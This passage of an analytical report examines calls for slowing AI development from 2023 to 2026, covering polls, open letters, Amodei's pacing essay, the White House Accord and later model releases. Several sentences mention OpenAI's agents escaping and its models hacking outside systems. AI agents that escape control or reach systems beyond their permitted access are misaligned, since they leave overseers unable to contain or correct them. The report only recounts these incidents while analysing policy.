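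These signatories mainly wanted the letter to draw attention to their concerns, which for many included misinformation, job losses or the concentration of power. Some hoped it would give companies an excuse to be cautious, others wanted to push governments to act, and others wanted to alert the public. They thought they had barely changed the chance of a pause and were counting on the letter's side effects.

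The sample was small, and the signatories who replied may differ from those who didn't. Still, the interviews show that many experts signing a letter is weak evidence that they expect extinction, or even that they favour the policy in the letter. Researchers' own risk estimates are a better guide to whether they expect extinction. Someone who later learns why people signed might also take the next letter less seriously.

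### Polls from 2023 to 2026

By late 2026, most Americans wanted AI to slow down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said companies should slow down.

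But many Americans already wanted AI development to slow down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63 per cent in February, months before the calls by company staff and chief executives. In August 2023, 72 per cent of voters preferred slowing AI development, according to a list of polls compiled by Public Citizen, a group that wants more regulation of AI.

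Three pollsters have each asked the same question repeatedly, which makes change easier to see. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) includes Quinnipiac's earlier results.

| Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
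|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in their own daily lives | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |

Concern in Pew's series changed most between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. In Gallup's series, opinion became more favourable after the 2023 letter, then less favourable again. Quinnipiac's figure was almost the same in September 2026 as in March, although the AI workers' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing all came between the two polls. If those calls affected how people felt about AI in their daily lives, something else must have offset most of the effect.

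Fear of extinction could still have grown, since none of the three questions mentions it. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Quinnipiac's figure is 73 per cent, but Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with, so comparing the two figures can't show how much opinion changed.

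Republicans and Democrats may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, 66 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats said it was. In the October AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said so. By then, President Trump had argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Republicans may have followed his lead, though differences between the two polls could also explain the wider gap.

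### Why a trend can't identify the cause

Several other things changed at the same time as the calls. The rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT as well as the open letter. In 2026, AI models became much more capable, and OpenAI's agents escaped. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs on a single day in April, both citing AI investment. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that electricity bills and data centres had also made people angry before extinction became a mainstream topic.

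Some of these events also caused the calls. An AI's escape can both frighten the public and prompt employees to write a letter, so public concern would rise after the letter even if nobody had read it. A pollster could better estimate the effect of a call for restraint by interviewing people every day and comparing those questioned just before an unexpected call with those questioned just after. This would work only in a week with no other important AI news, and such weeks were rare in 2026.

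Averages also miss rare but serious reactions. In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and authorities found a manifesto in which he warned of extinction by AI. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that the ideas in irresponsible talk about AI "do have consequences". We can't tell from one attack how much public warnings contribute to violence, but no opinion poll would detect an effect on a handful of people.

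### Whether warnings work as advertisements

In May 2023, AI scientists and executives, including Altman, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Critics dismissed it as hype (Popular Science, *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). Three years later, Altman made a similar accusation, calling Amodei's warnings about unemployment "fear-based marketing," according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Amodei had repeated those warnings just after Anthropic unveiled Mythos.

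The accusation depends on warnings attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why warnings and investment increased together. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made others worry about extinction. This explanation fits the order of events in 2022 and 2023 well, but it doesn't rule out that later warnings brought in some money.

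In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which could mean that readers saw it as more dangerous, more powerful or both. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the second experiment how powerful they thought AI was, but the main article doesn't report the results. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the headlines changed this belief.

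Investors are more optimistic about AI than the public. Interview Query's *New Research Says AI Hype Is Everywhere* describes a survey by the nonprofit JUST Capital in which 80 per cent of investors, but only 58 per cent of the public, expected AI to benefit society over the next five years. The survey did not measure how investors react to a warning. Economists could measure that with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an unexpected announcement with the price they would expect from movements in the wider market. They could not do this directly for Anthropic when Amodei published his September essay, because its shares did not yet trade publicly. A price rise would also be ambiguous, since investors might expect either a more powerful product or rules that kept competitors out.

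### What officials hear

The evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the September warning from someone who had worked at Anthropic for only four months drew 142 million views on X and led many members of Congress to call for new AI regulations. Amodei had made similar warnings for years, with less effect. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked in November how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry.

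These reactions show that politicians use insiders' warnings to argue for regulation, but some may have wanted regulation already. Trump heard many of the same warnings and still emphasised the race with China. It is also hard to tell whether members of Congress found the employee's argument convincing or just noticed how many voters were watching.

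## What happened after the calls of 2023 to 2026

A call for restraint slows AI only if developers change what they do. Of the five best-known calls since 2023, the first three led to no visible change in what companies built. The other two followed the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. An accident like that can prompt both a call and a slowdown, which makes the effects of these two calls harder to isolate. The dates help, because a call can't have caused a slowdown that began before it.

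### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter argued that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its risks would be manageable. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, it said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The proposed pause would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so only the leading companies had much to lose.

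Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. He announced it in July 2023, during the proposed pause, and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could build it without breaking the terms of the letter. A pause would also have helped him by giving xAI time to catch up with OpenAI. His signature was therefore very weak evidence that he would slow down when doing so was against his own interests.

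The leading companies carried on developing AI. Sam Altman, who had not signed the letter, said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 but was still building on GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the proposed six-month pause, but large models take many months to train, so this is not evidence that anyone paused. The letter had no visible effect on what companies built, roughly as the signatories interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec had expected.

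### The superintelligence statement and the remarks at Davos

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* had a much wider range of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 soon after publication, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right. Most of them had little to lose by signing because they don't build AI. The chief executives of the leading AI companies didn't sign, and by mid-December Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a new flagship model.

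Those releases didn't breach the proposed prohibition, since none of the models was superintelligent, but no leading company stopped aiming to build superintelligence. The idea of a ban reached the US Senate in September 2026, when Bernie Sanders pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By then Sanders could point to OpenAI's runaway agents, so the statement probably contributed only a little to his push.

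At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei supported a pause by every company, but neither committed to anything. A month later, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. That was consistent with Amodei's doubts about enforcing an agreement, but under the promise Anthropic might have stopped even if no other company did.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. At the same time, the company disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. These developments in AI are a more likely reason for the call than a conversation in Davos.

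Leaders' remarks may still have made it easier for employees to speak up. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement, noted in a comment on the website *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that Hassabis and other prominent figures had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

The July statement came from people who were building the models. An early version of its website listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. The table shows a count by company from the evening of publication, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

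| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares were higher among senior researchers. Signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of Anthropic's founders. Signing probably carried little risk for most employees, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The statement was therefore closer to a joint request from rival companies than to a staff protest. Almost nobody from Musk's company, by then part of SpaceX, appears to have signed.

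The signatories asked the US government for tools to slow AI development later. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate", as thezvi reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. If so, AI development could speed up considerably even if the signatories got everything they wanted.

Some slowing had already begun for other reasons. In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration restricted several frontier models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also paused training after its agents escaped, and had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

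In August, OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy. In 2025 it had promised to halt further development at that level until it had strong safeguards. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but thezvi writes that it was not interested in an extended pause and that Altman still wanted to release Astra soon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A change was thus already under way when the employees made their statement, and the escape explains OpenAI's caution better than the statement does.

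The statement had a more visible effect on politicians. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it on 4 August and went well beyond the employees' request, using the statement to argue for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

### Nine hours in September

Pressure on the companies grew in the days before Amodei's essay. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called recent incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Soon afterwards, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until shared safety standards were in place across companies. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our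 lives".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, and the heads of three rival developers endorsed it within nine hours, according to the times Berkowitz gives.

| Eastern time | Speaker | What he said | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the rise in capabilities | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic |
| 11 a.m. | Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
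| 12.30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | He agreed on the need to pace | None |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was right, but the details needed work | None |

Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. He said this in an interview on the Friday, before Amodei's essay came out, so it was not a response to the essay. OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Staying private may protect OpenAI from shareholders who want faster growth, but it doesn't limit how much the company spends on new models.

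Amodei proposed that each company first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, which is plausible because competition law often prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

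### Sacks's challenge and the share sale

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

Asking companies to act first is a reasonable way to test their sincerity. But Sacks's version is hard for any company to pass, because by his own argument a company that accepted his dare would be helping China. A company might also sincerely want a common rule but refuse to stop alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A better test would be whether Anthropic made the sacrifices it could make without anyone else's cooperation.

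Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. So the White House had little interest in Amodei's second step when he proposed it.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares gave critics another reason for suspicion. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which the company set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose serious risks, so the warning is only weak evidence that the company is sincere or that it is using a marketing trick.

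Amodei's argument gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the policy easier for companies to accept, but it also means a company interested only in profit could support it. The leading company might even prefer a rule that kept every competitor in its current position.

Anthropic has answered the charge of self-interest in several ways. In an earlier statement, Amodei pointed out that the company had supported exempting developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it doesn't address whether the rules would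 favour Anthropic over OpenAI or Google, whose revenues are far above the limit.

In his November essay, Amodei added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Its decision to withhold Mythos is an example. None of this rules out mixed motives, and a policy can be worth adopting even if its sponsor profits from it.

### Critics who wanted more than pacing

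Others thought the companies were asking for far too little. In August, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to demand a pause, quoting their companies' own promises to stop if AI became too dangerous. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn the promise he quoted. OpenAI's and Meta's promises applied only once a model reached a "critical" level, and the companies themselves would decide when that had happened. Public promises like these can give outsiders something to hold a company to, but the company can easily escape them.

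Nate Soares described the July statement as "softpedaling". He compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagreed about whether it had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing. He argued that officials would close such a bridge immediately, but the signatories had begun by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future. He also doubted that security measures and better oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

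thezvi replied that vaguer wording had allowed more people to sign. There is a real trade-off here, because a blunter statement might have told the public more about the danger but carried fewer important names. The wide agreement was valuable partly because employees learned how many of their colleagues and competitors wanted the option to slow down. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave this "common knowledge" as his reason for signing.

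Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation had become so dangerous that nobody should do capability research at a frontier company. He also rejected the shared assumption that no company could reasonably stop alone, arguing that if one stopped, others could follow more easily. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that stopping first can be worthwhile when a race is dangerous enough and rivals trust each other a little. No frontier company publicly accepted Irving's advice.

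### Evaluators, the Accord and the hotline

Anthropic kept its promise to admit outside evaluators. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of the evaluation group METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

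This is the clearest change in behaviour that followed any of the calls. Amodei had announced the measure before Anthropic took it and had invited competitors to follow. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for joining, since it had suffered the more serious accident and was under pressure from politicians. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a later promise to slow development, though they don't slow it themselves.

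On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

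Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord mentions possible future laws, which is consistent with either view. Soon after the calls, and perhaps because of them, Washington chose self-regulation without limiting the speed of AI development. If politicians treat the Accord as a substitute for legislation, the calls may have made the pacing that Amodei wanted less likely.

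When companies police themselves, staff who find a problem can't do much if their managers ignore them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside auditors are more useful if they can publish their findings or alert the government.

On 3 December, the White House said that the Accord's signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the signatories' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before it is settled what they should check. The deadlines make the Accord more concrete, but companies can meet them without delaying any models.

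The United States also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The White House announced it during a Chinese state visit, and governments usually prepare such visits for months, so his first essay probably wasn't the cause. The hotline could help one country respond if the other loses control of an AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, though, rivals are helped to stop by learning quickly that the other side has stopped, and a hotline for reporting incidents doesn't provide that information.

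### Reactions in China

China dismissed the American calls as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, published two days after Amodei's essay. Berkowitz saw no similar movement for restraint among Chinese developers.

Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on safety while keeping American limits on chip exports. In the summer he had also called for a crackdown on "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, because he feared that authoritarian governments would overtake the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that pacing was meant to slow both countries while preserving the American lead. Such an offer gives China little reassurance by Yoder's test.

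Chinese companies continued to release stronger models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 4 November. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot limited one dangerous ability without slowing its overall development, and there is no sign that it did so because of the American calls.

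### New models and spending since September

American companies also kept releasing models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic, which had called for restraint, still had the top-ranked model.

These releases don't prove that the September promises were empty. Developers had probably begun work on the models well before Amodei's essay, and he had warned that progress would "still seem fast" even with pacing. It will take longer to see whether companies have slowed the research that leads to later models.

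Spending has not slowed either. In November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. That means doubling every six months, as compute does in Gan's scenario. Companies order chips and data centres long in advance, and Anthropic could use the extra compute for customers or safety research. But if it keeps using the same share for capability research, that research will have four times as much compute within a year.

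Anthropic's postponed training run and 14-day waiting period have slowed its work slightly. Lifland estimates that each gains at most about two weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. OpenAI's halt to training in July remains the clearest case of a leading developer stopping, but it followed an accident rather than a call for restraint.
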